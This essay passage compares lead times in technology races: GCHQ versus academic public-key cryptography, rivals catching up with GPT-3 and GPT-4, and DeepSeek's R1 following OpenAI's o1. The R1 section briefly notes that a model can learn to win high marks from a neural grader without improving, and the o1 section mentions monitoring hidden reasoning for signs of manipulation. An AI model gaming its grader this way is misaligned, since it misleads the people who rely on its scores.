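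Another version, called key exchange, uses powers. Suppose two people openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. The first secretly chooses 6, calculates 3⁶ = 729, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The second secretly chooses 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The first then raises 11 to the 6th power, and the second raises 15 to the 7th. When they divide by 17, both get a remainder of 8, which becomes their key although neither sent it. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could try every possibility. But Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, estimated that with numbers about 1,000 binary digits long, each step would take the two users some 2,000 multiplications, while the eavesdropper would need about 10³⁰ operations.

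### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), the British military asked James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, in early 1969 to look into the rising cost of distributing keys. Ellis had assumed, like everyone else, that secure communication was impossible without a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on a scheme for private phone calls, in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, and the speaker needs no key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work this way too, and he proved within minutes that it could.

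Ellis's proof used three imaginary tables that everyone could see but that were too big for anyone to search backwards. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and gives the sender the entry. The sender uses that entry and the message to find a coded text in the second table. The recipient then uses the coded text and the secret number to find the message in the third table. In his January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, he claimed only that a solution existed in theory.

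GCHQ's mathematicians spent more than three years looking for a practical method of public-key encryption. Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory, joined in September 1973 and heard about the problem about six weeks later. He thought of multiplying primes and had a working method in half an hour. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said it had helped that he didn't know how many people had already failed.

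Cocks's school friend Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, did not believe the result and tried to find a flaw in it, but found another method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a scheme that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back, the sender removes the first lock and posts it again, and the recipient removes the second lock and opens the box. Williamson later found the simpler key exchange described above.

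### The same ideas in California and Massachusetts

In the autumn of 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a term paper on secure communication over insecure channels. In his scheme, the sender transmits a million puzzles, each containing a hidden key. The recipient solves one at random, which takes about a minute, and uses its key to send back a test message. The sender tries all million keys on the message to find the one the recipient used. An eavesdropper has to solve half the puzzles on average, which would take about a year. Merkle's professor could not follow the proposal, so Merkle dropped the course and continued alone.

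Whitfield Diffie, working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, started from a different problem, which was how to make a digital signature that anyone could check but only one person could produce. In May 1975 he realised that a function that was easy to undo only with secret information would provide this and would also solve the key-distribution problem. Hellman found the method of key exchange a year later. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described encryption with primes, now called RSA, in a memo of April 1977. Ellis considered RSA and Cocks's method variants of the same thing.

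| Idea | At GCHQ | Outside | Outside publication | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975 | June 1976 | About 64 months |
| Encryption with primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | February 1978 | About 40 months |
| Key exchange, counted from Williamson's first scheme | January 1974 | Hellman, May 1976 | November 1976 | About 28 months |
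| Key exchange, counted from Williamson's written description | August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | November 1976 | None: about 3 months behind |

The first lead would shrink to a little under five years if we measured it to Merkle's proposal instead of Diffie's idea, and grow to nearly six and a half years if we measured it to publication.

The lead in key exchange is the hardest to establish. Williamson first wrote the method down on 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, two months after a journal received Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of it much earlier, and that he himself had described it to colleagues several times. Ellis is probably right, since the 1974 scheme used most of the same mathematics. But no paper from before Hellman's discovery confirms his account, and he was writing in 1987,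 when the idea was already famous.

Official accounts are less careful about the dates. ETHW's *Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, a proposal for an engineering award, puts Cocks's solution in 1974 and Williamson's in 1975. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the method based on factoring, but Ellis credited it to Cocks and wrote that his own number theory was too weak to find it. GCHQ has since backed up the earliest date. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) announced that the agency was publishing copies of Ellis's original papers.

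Diffie had good reason to dispute GCHQ's claim, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that he accepted it as a case of parallel invention.

The two better-documented leads, of 64 and 40 months, are about as long as those for the MIRV and the fission bomb, and much longer than those in the three short rocket races. So a follower can take years to match even an invention that needs no factories. The academics also had less help than Stalin's scientists. Nobody had shown them that a solution existed, whereas the Soviet scientists had access to stolen documents and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

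Once the academics had the basic idea, they moved faster than GCHQ. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's method, while the academics took 23 months to get from Diffie's idea to the RSA memo. Secrecy may explain some of the difference. Diffie and Hellman sent early copies of their papers to anyone who might be interested, but at GCHQ the problem went unsolved until a number theorist joined the staff. Cocks then solved it in half an hour, so GCHQ might have had its method years earlier if more mathematicians had known about the problem.

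### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ told its foreign allies about the discovery and seriously considered using it but, according to Cocks, concluded that the method was too expensive. Ellis's work was meant to save money on keys, but the computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. In 1976, Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key.

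Williamson thought that existing technology was good enough, and that special equipment could reach the speed of a telegraph. But he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure, though he admitted that nobody could prove this for ordinary encryption either.

Managers also turned down a chance to profit from the lead. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted GCHQ to block the patent by publishing its work, but his superiors refused. According to Singh, they had begun to regret this by the early 1980s. In 1996 the company that marketed RSA products was sold for $200 million.

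The managers deserve less blame than it may seem, because the invention was not worth much to anyone at first. Hellman had expected strong commercial demand within five to ten years, but it took about twice as long. He estimated that the cost of computing fell by a factor of roughly 100,000 in the 25 years after 1978. GCHQ's lead therefore ended before many people could afford to use the invention.

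The invention was also most useful between strangers, such as customers and shops on the internet. An army knows in advance who its radio operators are and can send them keys by courier, even if that is expensive. Using the discovery in secret would mainly have saved GCHQ money. To gain more from it, the agency would have had to let other people use it, which would have ended the secrecy.

Diffie heard a rumour about the British work and went to see Ellis in September 1982. Ellis avoided the subject until Diffie asked him directly how he had invented public-key cryptography. Even then, Ellis would only say that "you people did much more with it than we did". This seems fair, since the academics had also worked out digital signatures, which Ellis did not list among GCHQ's discoveries.

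### A lead that nobody outside could see

When Hellman started working on cryptography in the early 1970s, most of his colleagues told him he was crazy. They doubted he could find anything new, because America's National Security Agency had been spending huge sums on the subject for decades. They were partly right, since a secret agency already had the main idea of public-key cryptography, but it was Britain's GCHQ. Hellman had no way to check, and if his colleagues had dissuaded him, GCHQ's lead might have lasted longer.

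GCHQ's lead stayed secret long after it had ended. The agency considered announcing its work in 1984 but dropped the plan during the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired British intelligence officer. It published Ellis's history in December 1997, almost 28 years after his first report. Ellis had died a few days earlier (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Anyone who compiled a list of technology races in 1990 would have put Stanford first for public-key cryptography and left GCHQ out.

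Bostrom could use this example only because GCHQ chose to reveal it. Discoveries that remain secret cannot appear in any list of past lags, so a forecaster cannot tell how common such leads are or how long they usually last. Estimates of who is ahead in AI have the same weakness when companies hold back their best models.

GCHQ did not follow the outsiders' work very closely either, although it was public. Cocks learned about RSA from an issue of *Scientific American* that he happened to read over lunch.

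### How the lead ended

Kokotajlo had listed leaks, spies and copied products as ways a leader loses its secrets. GCHQ lost its lead without any of these. Singh calls the academics' work "wholly independent", and the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* also says that Diffie and Hellman did not know about GCHQ's work. The order of the discoveries supports this, since GCHQ found encryption with primes before key exchange, while the academics found key exchange first. Ellis also started from a report about noisy telephone lines, whereas Diffie started by combining a way of identifying friendly aircraft with a way of protecting computer passwords.

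Better security could not have prevented the public rediscovery. Both groups were responding to the same problem, the growing number of people who needed keys, and the mathematics was available to anyone. At Stanford, one of Diffie's colleagues suggested raising numbers to powers as a calculation that is hard to reverse, and another suggested multiplying primes. GCHQ's two methods rest on the same two calculations. A leader whose discovery depends on widely known problems and tools should probably expect someone else to make the same discovery within a few years, however well it guards its files.

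One example cannot show how often rediscovery happens. It may also make rediscovery look more common than it is, because an agency has less reason to keep a secret once outsiders have published the same thing. Singh thinks GCHQ might never have revealed its work if the academics had not found it too.

### Chips as well as ideas

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research "requires only a personal computer". That was still true of much research at the time, and it made public-key cryptography look like a good comparison. It is no longer true of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, because training one takes data centres with many thousands of specialised chips as well as good ideas. Merkle could carry on without a laboratory or even a sympathetic professor. A student who worked out a leading AI company's training method today could publish it but not train a model of the same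 size.

Independent rediscovery can therefore end a company's lead in methods without ending its lead in models. Only a few organisations can afford to make full use of a rediscovered method, though for them it might remove most of the delay. A secret lead in AI could also be worth more than GCHQ's was, because a company that already has the chips can use a new method at once, and can use the resulting model for its own research without anyone outside adopting it.

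## GPT-3 and GPT-4, 2020 to 2024

On 28 May 2020 the American company OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model. Language models are programs that learn from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier models usually needed extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often translate, answer questions or write simple code after seeing a few examples.

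OpenAI mostly took an existing kind of model and made it about ten times bigger than any other. A follower had much less to invent than the academics who rediscovered public-key cryptography, but it needed a great many chips.

### Larger models from five countries

By the end of 2021, developers in China, South Korea, Israel, the United States and Britain had announced models larger than GPT-3. The table gives the lags in completed months.

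| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Lag (months) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 200 billion | April 2021 | 10 | Probably weaker |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | 11 | Unclear |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | 14 | About equal |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, United States | 530 billion | October 2021 | 16 | Probably better |
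| Gopher | DeepMind, Britain | 280 billion | December 2021 | 18 | Better |

The two earliest models show why size is a poor measure of whether a model matched GPT-3. *PanGu-α* (2021) used 2,048 of Huawei's own processors, but its largest model was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, less than a seventh as many as GPT-3. NAVER (2021), South Korea's largest internet company, announced that HyperCLOVA had more parameters than GPT-3 and had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean text, but gave no test scores. Its technical paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), concentrated on a version with 82 billion parameters. It is also hard to compare a mainly Korean or Chinese model with a mainly English one.

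The first good public evidence that another developer had matched GPT-3 came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that offered Jurassic-1 to outside developers in August 2021. In *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) compared the model with GPT-3 on ten sets of questions. Both averaged 66.7%, with Jurassic-1 doing better on three sets, worse on five and the same on two. The company was testing its own product, but it published the code so that others could check the results. It had saved some work by training Jurassic-1 with the settings in OpenAI's paper.

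Two months later, Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021) announced a model three times the size of GPT-3.

### The year DeepMind kept quiet

Gopher was the last model in the table to be announced, but DeepMind probably finished it before any of the others except PanGu-α. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates the model to December 2020, a year before the paper came out, and reports that Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks with published results. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 but hid it, as GCHQ had hidden its lead in cryptography, so outsiders could reasonably have thought that nobody had matched GPT-3 until Jurassic-1 came out in August 2021.

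The lag behind GPT-3 was therefore 7 months if measured to when DeepMind finished Gopher, or 18 months if measured to when it announced the model. The shorter figure understates OpenAI's lead a little because it starts from the publication of GPT-3, not its completion. Ben Cottier, who studied these models in 2022, estimated that OpenAI had held back its paper for about four months. The lag between the completion of the two models was probably at least 11 months.

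DeepMind, too, had already begun work on larger language models when it read about GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the work began soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 gave it "an organizational push". DeepMind's position was similar to that of the US Army, which already had most of what it needed when Sputnik launched.

### What slowed the followers down

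Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from Rethink Priorities, is the most detailed account of how others caught up with GPT-3. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text and had taken at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He found 13 such models by September 2022. He chose nine models for case studies, including GPT-3 and two clearly weaker ones, and used public sources to work out when each was finished, what it cost and who built it. He also consulted about 30 people, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

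The two main lags he reported were 7 months for DeepMind to have a better model than GPT-3, and 23 months for Meta to publish OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3.

Cottier concluded that the cost of computing was the biggest obstacle. He estimated that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. By 2022 Meta could do the same for about $1.7 million and $6 million, because it had better free software and newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. These estimates are rough, and his range for the $49 million figure is $15 million to $130 million. But computing cost so much more than salaries or data that he is probably right that it was the biggest obstacle.

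Engineering skill came next, because a model this size has to be split across hundreds of chips and training can fail in many ways. Cottier thought a leading laboratory could have copied GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total computing budget of about $2 million, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have needed about $10 million because they would have wasted more computing. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, set out to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from a cloud company and managed a model with 20 billion parameters. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with more than $10 million or a partnership with one.

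Published papers helped followers only modestly. Cottier estimated that knowing all the training settings would save a follower about 8% of the computing cost. He gave more weight to publicity about what GPT-3 could do, sponsors who paid for computing, and free software for training large models, in that order.

The richest followers mainly lacked the belief that a much bigger model would be worth the money. Google had the chips and the engineers, but it took about 18 months to produce PaLM, its first model better than GPT-3. Cottier thought Google had paid less attention to large language models than OpenAI or DeepMind had. Most of the lag came from starting late, so it looks more like the Soviet delay before Hiroshima than the later search for uranium. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, somebody else would have discovered what scale could do within about six months. By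 comparison, the academics took more than five years to rediscover the main idea of public-key cryptography.

### A GPT-3 to download

OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 over the internet but did not release its weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model independently. Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B in May 2022, but only to researchers it approved. The first similar model that anyone could download was BLOOM, which came out in July 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. French state agencies paid for its computing.

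OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, which was just close enough for Cottier to count it as a successful replication. Readers objected that people who used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3. Cottier replied that he would probably not call it a successful replication if he were starting again.

In November 2022 he was 90% confident that no model was both clearly better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download immediately. The closest was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and a Chinese start-up, but people had to apply for access. Such a model probably arrived in March 2023, when someone leaked Meta's LLaMA. Meta had reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. The lag for open models was therefore 23, 25 or 33 months, depending on how good and how open the model had to be.

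### Matching GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. This time it published test scores but kept the model's size and training method secret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model cost more than $100 million, which is at least twice Cottier's estimate for GPT-3.

The most widely quoted score was for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which GPT-4 got 86.4%. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%, but Google had run Gemini on each question up to 32 times and combined the answers. GPT-4 scored 87.3% by the same method. When both models answered after seeing five examples, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. Depending on the method, Gemini Ultra either matched GPT-4 after 8 months or fell slightly short, and the public could not use it until February 2024.

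Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had a stronger case for having caught up with GPT-4 when it released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. It reported 86.8% on the five-example test, and 50.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 had scored 35.7%. The lag was just under a year. OpenAI had since improved GPT-4, and Anthropic acknowledged that others had reported higher scores for the newer version.

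The website Chatbot Arena ranked models by having visitors type in a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they preferred. In January 2024 a version of Google's Bard chatbot overtook the original GPT-4 there, though Bard had the advantage of web search. On 26 March Claude 3 Opus overtook every version of GPT-4, including one that OpenAI had released less than five months earlier. OpenAI took back first place in April with another update.

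The table compares the lags of the nearest rival, the first open-weight model (one with downloadable weights) and the first Chinese model on the two kinds of test.

| Follower | MMLU exam | Blind user preference |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rival | 8 months (Gemini Ultra) or 11 (Claude 3 Opus) | 10 months (Bard) |
| Open-weight model | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 12 months (Command R+) |
| Chinese model | 18 months (Qwen2.5-72B) | 14 months (Yi-Large) |

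Both the open-weight and the Chinese lags were four months shorter when measured by user votes on Chatbot Arena than by scores on the MMLU exam. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in April 2024 but scored only about 76% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3% on MMLU that July. Arena users mostly asked everyday questions and probably favored clear, friendly answers, while MMLU required a lot of knowledge.

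The first Chinese claim to have matched GPT-4 came in October 2023, when Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said its Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior. He demonstrated the model on stage, which is weak evidence. Yi-Large, from the start-up 01.AI, passed the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in May 2024. On MMLU, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.3 points of the original GPT-4 in September, and DeepSeek-V3 beat it by two points in December.

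### "We have no moat"

Some people in the industry had expected the lead to disappear much faster. In April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out, a senior Google engineer argued in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning an advantage that protects a company from competitors. Someone shared the document on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau.

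Sernau thought the real threat to Google came from open models. The leak of LLaMA had given hobbyists a capable model, and within weeks they had it running on laptops. They could adapt it for about $100 with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additions and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They could also build on one another's additions. Sernau concluded that giant models were slowing Google down, because small ones improved faster. He also doubted that secrecy could help, since Google's researchers regularly took what they knew to other companies. He thought few customers would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

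Sernau's evidence did not show that an open model was close to GPT-4, because it compared open models with Bard and the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Vicuna, an open model that cost $300 to train, had reached "parity" with Bard, but GPT-4 had judged the comparison, a method Sernau himself called suspect. In another test, people chose an open model's answers 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%.

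Several of the new models had also been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so they depended on OpenAI, the company they were supposed to overtake. Later that spring, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, some of whom had built one of the models Sernau praised, found that this training mostly taught models to copy ChatGPT's style. People rated the answers highly, but the models were little more accurate than before.

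Patel, Ahmad and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed with the memo. Altman went much further that June. When asked in Delhi whether a small team with $10 million could build something comparable, he said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training such models, but that people should try anyway.

Most of Sernau's predictions turned out wrong over the next year and a half. Google and Anthropic were the first to match GPT-4, and both kept their models' weights private. The open models that followed came from well-funded companies rather than hobbyists, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Customers did pay, and OpenAI took in several billion dollars in 2024. But Sernau was right that OpenAI could not keep its advantage for long. At least two companies matched GPT-4 within a year even though its design was secret, and one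 of them, Anthropic, was run by people who had left OpenAI.

### A year's lead and Bostrom's range

The nearest rival took 7 to 14 months to match GPT-3 and 8 to 11 months to match GPT-4. The GPT-3 figure is 7 months if one counts Gopher's completion and 14 if one waits for Jurassic-1's published scores. Both leads fall towards the lower end of Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years. They are shorter than the 20-month median of his six races, but none of those races had a lag between 4 and 36 months. In 2019, Kokotajlo guessed that the first AI company would be about a year ahead of the second, which was closer to these leads than any single case in Box 5.

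A lead of this length was also enough for the six-month safety pause that Bostrom had described in 2017. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, by its own account, spent six months making it safer before releasing it. No rival announced a comparable model for another eight months. OpenAI could not have known beforehand that it had this much time, because a competitor might have had an unannounced model, as DeepMind had in 2020. The pause was also easier to accept because OpenAI would have lost some customers and publicity by coming second with a chatbot, not control of the future.

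Later gaps were shorter than the leads of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so neither lead is a good guide to them. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a close rival, R1, about four months later.

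## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

GPT-3 and GPT-4 were better versions of a kind of program that other companies already had. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a language model called o1, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. No competitor had shown such a model. A reasoning model writes out a "chain of thought", in which it can try a method, find a mistake and start again. The release of o1-preview is the closest AI has come to a first weapons test, because every competitor learned at once that the new capability was possible.

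The biggest gains were in mathematics. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores on the AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, got 9% of the questions right on a single attempt. o1-preview got 45%, and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, got 74%.

### What the announcement gave away

OpenAI did not publish o1's size, training data or algorithm, but it disclosed that it used reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries a task, gets a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME scores. In one, accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and in the other it rose with more computing time on each question. Both charts used logarithmic scales, so each further gain took several times as much computing.

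A competitor could get most of a research plan from this. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the final answer, so nobody has to grade the steps. A company with a good language model could collect problems with known answers, train the model on them for a long time, and expect its scores to keep rising. Before September, the company would have been risking its computing power on a method whose gains might stop early.

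The general idea behind reasoning models was public before September 2024, when the news came that it worked on a large scale. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning that mastered Go as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". In late 2023, Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* pointed out that OpenAI had published two papers on solving school maths problems and that DeepMind was also doing important work on the subject.

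OpenAI tried to protect its lead by hiding the full chains of thought. It published a few examples, but customers saw only a summary. Its reasons included user experience, monitoring unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the last reason to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid for. OpenAI was still guarding the chains of thought two years later, when its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract them.

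### Replies from five companies

On 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) announced the first close competitor, R1-Lite-Preview, which it said had matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on the AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, but did worse on graduate-level science, logic puzzles and one of the coding tests. DeepSeek let users read the whole chain of thought. It also reproduced one of OpenAI's charts for its own model, showing that accuracy on the AIME rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000.

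Google released its first reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 19 December 2024 (Willison, *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, 2024). It used techniques pioneered by o1, according to Albergotti's *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model* (2024). DeepSeek released the finished R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. Two days later Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a paper on its own model, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which also reported matching o1. Elon Musk's xAI and then Anthropic followed in February.

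The table gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

| Model | Date | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | | 135.3 |
| DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | No score |
| OpenAI, o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 142.3 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 135.9 (January version) |
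| OpenAI, o3 (announced) | 20 December 2024 | 99 | 146.8 (April version) |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.3 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 | 138.7 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.6 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 144.0 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because Epoch AI's margins of error are about two points or more either way. R1 was probably better than o1-preview and probably a little worse than the full o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same as o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model from a company other than OpenAI to score higher.

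### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its method in much more detail than OpenAI had. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They first trained it further by reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model, R1-Zero, using problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check.

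For each problem, the model produced 16 attempts. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a second reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The training program then compared each attempt with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

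After 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers had become much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had given it worked examples of how to check its own work. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so R1-Zero did not learn all of this from scratch. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to grade the reasoning because it had found that a model can learn to get high marks from such a grader without improving.

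R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. To make R1, the researchers went back to the base model and added four stages:

1. They trained it on thousands of readable examples, which they made by cleaning up R1-Zero's correct solutions.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the resulting model produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set.
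4. They finished with more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek estimated that all this cost $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the base model and earlier experiments, so it covers only adding reasoning to an existing strong model. Cottier had found that computing power was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, but it was a much smaller obstacle to adding reasoning for anyone who already had a strong model.

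The recipe also shows why hiding o1's reasoning gave OpenAI limited protection. R1-Zero's rewards depended on the final answer, so DeepSeek could start without examples of o1's reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add such text deliberately. The data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so those answers should have come from older models. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation (training on the outputs of OpenAI's models).

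### Level with a model that OpenAI had already passed

On the AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question paper. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, R1 was rated 2,029 and o1 2,061. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, below both o1 (75.7%) and o1-preview (73.3%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of testing o1, because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

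R1's weaknesses were mostly outside the subjects that its rewards covered. It correctly answered 30% of a set of obscure factual questions, compared with 47% for o1, and it could not use a search engine or a calculator. But four days after its release, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on users' votes.

OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 appeared. DeepSeek had therefore matched the first reasoning model but had not caught up with OpenAI. The first competing model to score higher than o3 on the ECI was xAI's Grok 4, on 9 July 2025, more than six months after OpenAI announced o3 but less than three months after OpenAI released it to the public.

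### Four months or eighteen

OpenAI worked on reasoning models for more than a year before releasing one. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to mid-2023.

The press heard about the work that November, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman. Hetzner (2023) relayed a Reuters report that researchers had warned the board about a discovery, which other reports linked to a project named Q\*. According to the Reuters story on NDTV, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) noted that a source had told The Verge the board never received a letter with such a warning.

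Later reports connect Q\* to o1. In July 2024, *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024), another Reuters story, carried by The Star, reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q\*. It also reported that two people had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which Q\* answered science and maths questions that no commercially available model could. When o1 came out, Metz (2024) reported that OpenAI had called it Strawberry internally.

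The lag therefore depends heavily on where one starts counting.

| Counted from | Counted to | Lag (completed months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first results, mid-2023 | R1 | About 18 |
| Press reports of Q\*, November 2023 | R1 | 13 |
| Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | R1 | 4 |
| Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | 2 |
| Release of the full o1, December 2024 | R1 | 1 |
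| Release of the full o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first rival with a higher ECI | 3 |

Four months is the best figure to compare with the lags for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which also run mostly from one public release to another. It equals the satellite and ICBM lags in Box 5. The 18-month figure is less fair to DeepSeek because it compares OpenAI's first promising experiment with DeepSeek's finished product. DeepSeek must have had promising results by November 2024, when it released its preview, so the lag between the two companies' first promising results was at most about 17 months and may have been much shorter.

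### Demonstration or parallel work

The timing suggests that the release of o1-preview sped up other developers. OpenAI was alone in the field for more than a year after its first results, but at least five other developers produced reasoning models within six months of the release. The earlier rumours about Q\* had a less visible effect. Outsiders had good reason to doubt them, much as Beria doubted his spies' reports on the atomic bomb until Hiroshima.

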